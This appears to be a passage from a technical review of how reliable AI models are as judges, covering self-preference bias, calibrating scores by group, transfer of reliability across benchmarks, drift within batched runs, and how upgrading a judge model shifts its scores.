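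Without labels, the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The researchers then labelled selections of matched quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points relative to the other label, while the selection's true source had no detectable effect.

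In a follow-up with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it does not simply make judges more generous.

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, however, showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model's name may affect a judge differently from the words "your own". Together, the two studies suggest that most of the bias in ordinary blind comparisons comes from the content or style of the answers, and that explicitly labelling an answer as the judge's own can add a separate bias.

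### Percentages in the UDA study

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger range of self-preference in *UDA*. They had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings. The models' ratings of themselves ranged from 38% below the average of the other judges' ratings, for GPT-4o, to 90% above it, for GLM-4-Flash.

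The signs show that some judges rated themselves higher than the other judges did and some lower, but the sizes of the percentages are not meaningful, because only differences between Elo ratings matter. If a model rates itself 190 and the other judges rate it 100, the difference is 90%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce that to 8% without changing any predicted result. The comparison also relies on the other judges not sharing errors, as does *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference against three outside judges.

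UDA, another method for reducing these biases, trains a small network to adjust the Elo updates so that each judge's ratings move closer to the average of all the judges. On 100 new prompts with human labels, it raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the unadjusted average of all ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a team that already has ten judges would do better to average their ratings.

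Making judges agree more can also make them less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed information about how similar each answer was to the judge's own, the judges agreed with one another slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51.

### Hiding cues and checking each group

Removing names and ownership labels takes almost no effort, but it leaves cues to the writer's group in the text. GPT-4o guessed the essay writers' first-language background correctly about 82% of the time, which is worse than always guessing "native", since about 90% of the writers were native speakers. On the topic with the most non-native writers, though, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing "native", so the essays did contain usable cues. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would remove more of them but could also change the quality of the answers.

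When the groups are AI models, a team can exclude judges from the same family as any model under test, or balance the model families on its panel of judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

To check other groups, a team needs reference labels for each language or group it scores, with enough answers in every score band to estimate both β₂ and β₃. Ten answers per group, as in *BabelJudge*, are too few. If a gap appears, the best remedy is one that applies to everyone, such as a clearer rubric or a better judge. For example, a rubric for science answers could state that grammar does not count. The team could then repeat the check.

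### Calibrating scores by group

A team could also correct each group's scores separately. If a judge scores Swahili answers 0.4 points too low at every level of quality, adding 0.4 to each Swahili score removes the average gap. This correction is easy to defend when the aim is to compare chatbots across languages, if the reference labels are sound.

Correcting scores by group is harder to defend when the judge is grading people. Two pupils could hand in identical essays, get the same score from the judge and end up with different marks because of their first language. Because the correction is an average, it gives extra points to a fluent non-native writer whom the judge never marked down, and too few to one whom it marked down heavily. A pupil with two first languages may not fit either group. If the human scores used to calculate the correction are biased, the correction adds that bias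 to the marks.

Adjusting scores or cutoffs by group may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other laws apply to schools and in other countries.

If the judge underrates one group, leaving the scores alone also treats groups differently, because pupils in that group need better work to get the same score. Human markers could instead review every essay near the pass mark, whoever wrote it. This would correct some of the judge's errors while holding all pupils to the same standard, but it would miss pupils whose essays the judge had wrongly scored far below the pass mark.

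## Does reliability on one kind of task carry over to another?

A team that has tested an AI judge on chatbot replies may also want to use it on computer code or research plans. Whether the test results still apply depends partly on whether the new task has correct verdicts, as checking a sum does, or lets careful readers disagree, as comparing poems does.

When there is a correct verdict, the judge needs enough skill to find it. Checking whether a pupil wrote that ice is less dense than water requires only reading, while checking a proof can require as much mathematical skill as writing one. A reference answer makes the task easier because the judge only has to compare the response with it. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff supplied the correct answers to difficult questions, every judge they tested was over 92% accurate.

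A judge's reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality, because noise and position bias determine more verdicts when the answers are close. If experts disagree about which answer is better, no judge can agree with all of them.

### The same judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues also compared their 21 judges' verdicts with the labels in three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers from mathematics, coding and other fields, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows kappa for five of the judges, with their ranks among the 21.

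| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13th) | 0.633 (8th) | 0.886 (2nd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) | 0.798 (15th) |

The gap between the best and worst judges was 13.5 points on MT-Bench (0.376 to 0.511) and 60.4 points on JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875). Llama 3.3 70B's fall from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench looks dramatic partly because small differences in score separate the MT-Bench ranks, with only 0.035 between 5th place and 17th. But Llama was also weak on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

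The judges rank similarly on JudgeBench and RewardBench (Spearman correlation 0.89), but their ranks on either benchmark have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their ranks on MT-Bench. Results on one test of correctness therefore predict results on another better than results on chatbot preferences do.

Disagreement among people explains some of the narrow range on MT-Bench, but probably not most of it. In the 2023 study, experts agreed with one another on 81% of comparisons, excluding ties. They would agree at that rate if they all chose the same answer on 62% of pairs (the clear pairs) and chose at random on the other 38%. No judge can do better than chance on the random choices, so differences between judges must come from the clear pairs. The judges' raw agreement ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, and that 6.3-point range would be about 10 points on the clear pairs alone, compared with a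 range of 32 points on JudgeBench. Most of these models can apparently recognise the chatbot answer that people prefer, but far fewer can tell which of two solutions is correct.

Norman and colleagues tried to turn off the models' built-in reasoning, but they list no setting that does this for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, both of which reason before answering. Those two ranked 12 and 6 places higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Other models might have done better on JudgeBench if they had also been free to reason.

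Consistency also differed between tasks. When the answers swapped places, the average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, and it was higher on JudgeBench for 13 of the 17 judges tested this way. Llama 3.3 70B's rate went from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 3.5% to 2.0%.

Both directions fit the earlier model of position bias, in which order matters less as the quality gap grows. A judge sees almost no gap if it can't tell which solution is right, but a large one if it finds the mistake. A low flip rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on hard ones.

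### Is the gap between agreement and kappa due to chance?

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement these figures imply:

e = (a − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69.

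This is far too high. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and Norman and colleagues describe its labels as balanced, so chance agreement would be about 0.33. A raw agreement of 0.849 would then give a kappa of 0.77.

The 34-point gap between raw agreement and kappa is probably so large because of ties. The raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people labelled as ties, but the kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.511 and a chance agreement of 0.33 imply a raw agreement of about 0.67 on all comparisons. About half of the gap would then come from including ties and the rest from correcting for chance. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 fell by a similar amount once ties were counted.

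If both measures left out ties, chance agreement would be about 0.5 and Gemini's kappa would be about 0.70. The kappa of 0.51 is also valid. It includes ties, so it reflects whether the judge recognises them, which matters for some uses. But subtracting a kappa that includes ties from an agreement rate that excludes them doesn't measure the effect of chance.

The JudgeBench figures have a similar problem. They imply a chance agreement of 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, but these should be nearly equal. Both judges matched over 95% of the labels, so both must have used each verdict about as often as it appears in the labels. The two measures probably cover different verdicts there too. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the comparison between benchmarks, because raw agreement alone varied five times as much on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

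### Prediction sets for four criteria

Even within one task, a judge may be better at some criteria than others. Gupta and Kumar studied this with the four judges and 30 news articles from their work on cycles. Each judge scored 240 summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, consistency with the article and fluency. Gupta and Kumar then used split conformal prediction, which turns each score into a set of scores likely to contain the human score.

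The method needs a calibration set of n answers that humans have scored. The auditor records how far the judge's score was from the human score on each answer and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To cover the human score with probability 1 − α, the auditor uses the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The prediction set for a new answer contains every score within that threshold of the judge's score.

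Suppose the errors on nine calibration answers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the auditor wants 80% coverage. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the auditor uses the eighth-smallest error, which is 1. If the judge gives a new answer a 3, its prediction set is therefore 2, 3 and 4. If new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers, such sets will contain the human score at least 80% of the time on average. This is true for any judge, but the 80% is not guaranteed for each individual answer or type of answer.

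Gupta and Kumar used half the summaries for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. The table shows how many of the five possible scores the prediction sets contained on average.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

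A set that contains all five scores rules none of them out. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, and that any of the four judges can assess relevance and coherence reliably. Their conclusion is too strong for coherence, because two judges' sets covered nearly the whole scale and Mistral's ranking of systems was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

The method counts strictness as error, so the judges may be able to assess fluency despite their wide prediction sets for it. Suppose people give every summary a 5 and a judge gives every summary a 3. Every error is 2, so each prediction set runs from 1 to 5. Adding two points to every score would shrink each set to a single, correct score. Something like this may have happened here, since Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries were uniformly fluent. An auditor should therefore correct for strictness before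 comparing criteria.

### Does a wide set mark a difficult document?

Gupta and Kumar also interpret a wide prediction set as a sign that a document is hard to judge. As evidence, they report that different judges tended to have wide sets for the same summaries. The average correlation between two judges' set sizes was 0.32 to 0.38 for three criteria and 0.10 for coherence.

But for a given judge, criterion and calibration set, the threshold is the same for every summary, so the sets differ in size only because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a threshold of 2, the sets for scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 contain 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 scores. A set's size therefore shows only how close the judge's score is to the middle of the scale. Two judges will have wide sets for the same summaries if both give those summaries scores near the middle, even if the summaries are easy to score.

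Across all judges and criteria, set size correlated with the judge's actual error at 0.576. Much of this correlation follows from the method, because a judge that makes large errors on a criterion gets a large threshold and therefore wide sets. For single criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Severe scoring could produce some of the remaining correlation. If people give nearly every summary a 5, a judge's 3 will have both a larger error and a wider set than its 5.

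Gupta and Kumar suggest that people check the answers whose sets cover the whole scale. With a threshold of 2, they would check every answer that got a 3 and none that got a 5, however doubtful the 5 was. Finding difficult answers requires a threshold that varies between answers, for example in proportion to how much the judge's score changes over repeated calls.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that has no objectively correct verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

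Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Recordings of the discussions showed several causes of disagreement. For example, researchers expected different results from the same technique or gave different weight to importance and novelty. In 17% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues then selected pairs with clearer labels. Agreement rose to 68% when they counted only post-discussion judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. They also required the same researcher to have scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. For these, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

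The estimate compares scores from researchers who may each have read only one of the two proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 19 AI judges in the test had accuracies between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but luck could account for part of its lead. If 19 judges each guessed once at random on each of the 92 pairs, the best of them would get about 60% on average. Baig and colleagues averaged each judge's results over two prompts and both answer orders, which reduces the role of luck. Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, though this comparison used the same 92 pairs.

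The AI judges fell short partly because they often rewarded proposals for how well they answered the question that had prompted them, mainly when both proposals answered the same question. The rubric, which the judges shared with the researchers, said not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

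Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the judges' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The judges with the largest changes tended to be the least accurate, even after averaging their probabilities over both orders.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Their skill at other tasks evidently did not carry over to this one. A score reliably below 50% would suggest a systematic difference in criteria, because random errors only move scores towards 50%. But if all 19 judges had guessed, the lowest score would have been about 40% on average, so the lowest actual score, 41%, is weak evidence of such a difference.

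The labels are also limited because the timetable gave researchers about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, so a judge that disagrees with a label may sometimes be right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

More labels would at least reduce the role of luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. But the reviewers had read the submitted papers, so their scores may partly reflect how well the researchers carried out the work.

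### Which tasks are likely to cause trouble?

Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of tasks, but it is now dated because the 11 models they tested are from 2024 or earlier. They introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments. The judges matched people well on some datasets and poorly on others. Their agreement depended on the quality being judged, whether the human raters were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for the specific task before using it.

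More recent results suggest that this is still good advice, even when the judge and the texts stay the same. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which GPT-6 Astra judged research papers written by AI systems. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The type of material can also matter. Some judges in Choi and colleagues' study were much less consistent on images than on text.

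Judges need to be tested directly, because a model that does a task well may not judge it well. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with how well they choose between two possible continuations of a long task. GPT-5.5 was 8th at coding and 2nd at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was 5th at coding and 10th at choosing. The 95% interval for the correlation between the two benchmarks runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so coding ability could predict choosing ability very well or hardly at all.

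The best-supported warning sign is that the judge has to work out the correct answer for itself. Low agreement among experts is another, but it may mean either that the judge is poor or that the task lacks a common standard. In the second case, a better judge won't help until someone decides what the standard is. Verdicts are less stable when the answers are similar in quality, though mistakes may also matter less then. A rubric that conflicts with a judge's tendencies, as in the research proposals, can make the judge wrong more often than chance.

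A swap test on the new material is an easy first check because it needs no labels. On JudgeBench, the flip rates that Norman and colleagues measured have a rank correlation of −0.89 with the judges' kappas. Those judges differed widely in ability, so the relationship may be weaker among judges of similar ability. A judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can also have a low flip rate. Detecting this requires labelled examples from the new task, including some pairs in which the better answer lacks the features that the judge is likely to favour regardless of quality.

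## Does a new version of a judge score as the old one did?

A judge that passes its tests today may score the same answers differently next month. This can happen in four ways:

- **New weights.** The team or the provider replaces the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to a prompt.
- **A silent change by the provider.** The model's name stays the same, but the provider changes the model or the software that runs it.
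- **A changed prompt.** Someone rewords the instructions, often while switching to a new model.
- **Drift within a run.** The model and instructions stay the same, but the judge scores many answers in one prompt or conversation, and the earlier ones affect the later ones.

A judge can change silently because a hosted model's name is often an alias that the provider can point to a different model. When Temkit (2026) used the name "deepseek-chat" in *AMEL* in May 2026, it pointed to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it may point to another model later. Sunkavalli checked for silent changes by having the judges rescore the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points in the study. Sunkavalli found none, but the study was too short to show how rare they are.

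### Drift within a run

Leniency drift means that a rater gradually gives higher scores to work of the same quality. Researchers have long studied it, and its opposite, in people. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for every marking session:

β_t ~ N(β_{t−1}, σ).

A rater's severity in session t is centred on its severity in the previous session, and σ is the typical size of the change. The larger a rater's σ, the further its severity can drift over time.

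Human examiners can become stricter or more lenient over time. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022), examiners in a medical exam scored the same filmed performances either early or late in a session. The average was 19.9 early and 18.6 late, on a scale from 6 to 27, so these examiners became stricter. The paper cites an earlier study in which scores rose by 0.88% per exam station, but the candidates may have been improving. Strictness also changes over years. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* found that the severity of 749 British medical examiners in one period correlated at only 0.455 with their severity in the next. The correlation was 0.598 among the 157 who had seen the most candidates, because their severity was easier to estimate.

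AI judges' verdicts depend on what else is in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful and whether short science answers were correct. Rewording the instructions or renaming the item labels changed 4% to 8%. One pupil's correct answer was marked correct on its own and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches.

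Accuracy hardly changed because there were about as many new errors as corrected ones, as can happen after rewording. Most of the effect on decisions came from the order of the other items and the position of the item itself. Xie and Alanwar also edited the judges' output partway through. Replacing a judge's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, without changing any of the items, altered 7% to 23% of the decisions that followed. Replacing the text of the other items altered 9% to 26%.

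Batching can also change how strict a judge is overall. The small Gemma 4 model flagged 49% of comments when given them one at a time and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% either way. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions between batches. On star ratings for reviews, which are easier to judge, the five small models changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions.

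Temkit tested twelve models on yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier exchanges changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of cases. Fifty had about the same effect as five, so the change looks more immediate than gradual.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that any history, even one with equal numbers of each answer, pushes judges towards "no". But by the paper's own formula, its negative scores mean that "no" became less common after histories that were balanced or mostly "no". The judges may therefore have become more lenient, and a separate test on code supports this. In that test, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of "yes" rose from 0.13 both after mostly-"yes" histories and after mostly-"no" ones.

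In another test, three judges worked through 21 items in one conversation. When good and bad items alternated, the share of "no" answers showed no trend. The share rose steadily when the items were sorted from good to bad, but that would happen even with a judge that did not drift.

Earlier scores can also reach a judge through stored data. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) attached a random score to each answer, presented it as a real earlier score, and concluded that such scores compromise the judge's independence.

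The simplest remedy for all of these effects is to judge each answer in a new prompt without earlier scores. This need not cost much more if the provider stores the shared instructions and charges less for reusing them. Separate prompts make verdicts independent of one another but not necessarily more accurate. Xie and Alanwar found that the majority verdict from 15 batches was sometimes closer to the human label than the verdict on the item alone when the two differed.

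### Three ways a new version can fail to match

When the weights change, the average score may go up or down, but it is not the only thing that can change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe the score that version v gives to answer x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) is a list of the answer's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w_v is the weight that the version gives to each. The offset b_v makes the version more lenient or stricter overall, and the increasing function g_v converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can differ in any of these:

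- If only b changes, the **origin** of the scale moves. All answers shift in the same direction and stay in the same order.
- If the balance of the weights in w changes, the **order** of some answers changes. Suppose one proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another has 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first wins by 6.8 to 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the second wins by 6.8 to 5.6.
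- If g becomes nearly flat, the scale loses **resolution**, and answers of different quality get the same score.

The table shows an example of each with five answers.

| Answer | Old score | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

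The average changes only when the origin moves. This is also the easiest problem to fix, because subtracting 1 from each new score restores the old one. No such correction works when the order changes, because two answers with the same old score can get different new scores. When resolution is lost, the new scores contain no information that could be used to recover the old ones.

### Upgrades of three open models

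Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. All are open models, so they could keep the weights of both versions fixed and rule out silent changes. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores for each stage.

The judges scored machine-learning research proposals from *SoundnessBench*. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals. A separate pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral, tested whether the anchor results held for other proposals.

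The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations. The last two columns give Kendall's tau on the pool, first between the two versions and then between two runs of the same version.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | Tau, old and new | Tau, same version (old; new) |
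|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

Between versions, Qwen's scores mainly shifted by a common amount. The ranking of proposals also changed slightly more than it did between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang stress that a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. For Qwen, this is weak evidence of a change beyond a shift or stretch of the scale, because most of that variation was noise, which no correction can predict. Two measurements of how far each proposal moved had a correlation of only 0.25.

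Gemma's overall shift is uncertain. The 95% interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the result on the anchors was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Although the average shift is small, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the top third.

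Stretching the scale would also produce this reversal, which the paper treats as a sign that the order of the proposals changed. If the new version spreads out scores that the old one compressed, weak proposals will score lower and strong ones higher without changing rank. The tau of 0.51 is better evidence that the order changed, because it is well below the 0.70 and 0.82 for repeated runs.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, even though its written comments were specific to each proposal and shared few phrases. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, which the old version did not. The new version could therefore still detect some differences in quality, but its scores no longer reflected them.

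Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the new version was more lenient than the old one, but it used a range of scores and separated good code from bad almost as well. The loss of resolution therefore depended on the weights, the prompt and the task together.

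Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when Mistral was upgraded, but 86% of pairs had tied scores, so much of the selection depended on the rule for breaking ties. A later comparison in the same paper implies that 34% changed.

### Would the same facts produce the same scores?

Two versions might disagree because one has information that the other lacks. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same five or six facts that another model had extracted about each proposal. As a placebo, they gave the models general statements about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning.

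The real facts narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the test ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. The placebos narrowed it by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, so any effect the facts had probably came from adding text rather than from its content.

This rules out a shortage of basic facts as the main cause of the gap, but a difference in what the versions detect could still explain it. In the paper's example, the facts mostly repeat the proposal, and across all proposals they touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had found. Tests that gave the judges short lists of actual defects were inconclusive. The lists seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen but hardly narrowed it for Gemma, and a follow-up with Mistral was too imprecise to show whether they help.

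The judges' comments suggest that the old and new versions often respond to different things. Another model compared the two versions' comments on proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. The assessments were essentially the same for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. In most of the other cases, the new version cited different defects. The formula above doesn't account for this, because it assumes that both versions' scores are based on the same qualities z(x) and differ only in how those qualities are turned into a score.

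### Five version changes in essay scoring

Most teams use hosted judges, whose weights they can't inspect or keep. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of hosted judges, each an older and a newer version, on the Portuguese essays scored out of 1,000. A positive shift means the newer version was more lenient.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
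|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, or about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Sonnet's two upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last one.

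Sunkavalli predicted that strictness would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same, so a team tracking only agreement would miss the change. The results refuted this. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, and the study could not show that it stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value in any of them.

The prediction failed partly because the measure chosen, weighted kappa, is affected by how strictly a judge scores. Correlation, which is not affected by strictness, changed by at most 0.03. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, kappa fell by 0.11 although correlation rose slightly.

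### Are newer judges stricter or better?

Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of hosted models on the same anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash, a smaller model in the same series. Including the eight upgrades above, five changes were towards leniency, four were towards strictness and one was unclear. These ten are not a random sample, but they are enough to show that newer judges are not reliably stricter, contrary to a belief that Zhang and Yang describe as common.

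The belief that newer judges are better has more support. Newer versions of Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than older versions did, and correlation with human essay scores stayed level or rose slightly in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons. But separation fell slightly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and collapsed for Mistral.

Yang and colleagues compared four successive versions of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, and found little improvement in accuracy on pairwise comparisons. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one version to the next, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

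Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain. On LLMBar, the set of misleading pairs, it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, the 32-billion model was no more accurate than the 1.7-billion model (76.9% against 77.9%).

The stronger judges were less biased, but swapping the answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 32% of the smallest Qwen model's. Two MiniMax versions with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is wrong on 15% of pairs, their disagreement can range from 0% of pairs, if they make the same errors, to 30%, if they have no errors in common.

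Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges. Its ranking was therefore probably better than its predecessor's, but the change in order made the old and new scores incompatible.

### Recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose having both versions score a set of anchors before the new one goes into use, which takes about 200 calls. The team then checks for the three failures, starting with the most serious:

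- **Resolution lost: withhold the new version.** The warning signs are a single score that accounts for more than half of the results, or a separation below 0.30 between good and flawed anchors.
- **Order changed: rescore, or keep the old version.** The sign is that the two versions agree on the order less well than either agrees with itself on a second run.
- **Origin moved: recalibrate.** The sign is that the versions disagree about more than 10% of pass/fail decisions, without either of the more serious problems.

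The paper applies the test for order less strictly than it is stated. Qwen fails the test, but the paper treats that upgrade mainly as a shift in the scale's origin. The paper also recommends recalibration for the GPT pair, which fails too. On the anchors, the tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs. With enough data, almost any upgrade would fail, so a team should also check how many of its decisions would change, beyond those that change when the old version is run again.

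Recalibration works better for averages than for individual verdicts. In Sunkavalli's simulation, recalibrating both Sonnet versions with 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, and 95% of individual corrections were accurate to within 13 points. For the GPT pair, recalibration cut disagreement about which proposals to accept from 33% to 19%. It can't change which proposals are in the top 30%, because it keeps them in the same order.

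The anchors must also resemble the material that the judge will score. They overstated Gemma's shift and understated the GPT pair's shift, which was 0.73 on the pool. The old Gemma version scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the anchors provided little evidence about how to convert lower scores. Every correction based on the anchors predicted the new scores less accurately than the uncorrected old scores did.

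To rescore, a team runs the new version on every old answer it will compare with a new one, so it must have kept the answers as well as their scores. The team can instead keep using the old version if its weights are open, but a hosted version can become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study.

If the scores lose resolution, the team can try another prompt and repeat the test. The team needs to check the scores because the written comments may seem normal, as they did with Mistral.

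## When scores fall, has the judge changed or the system it scores?

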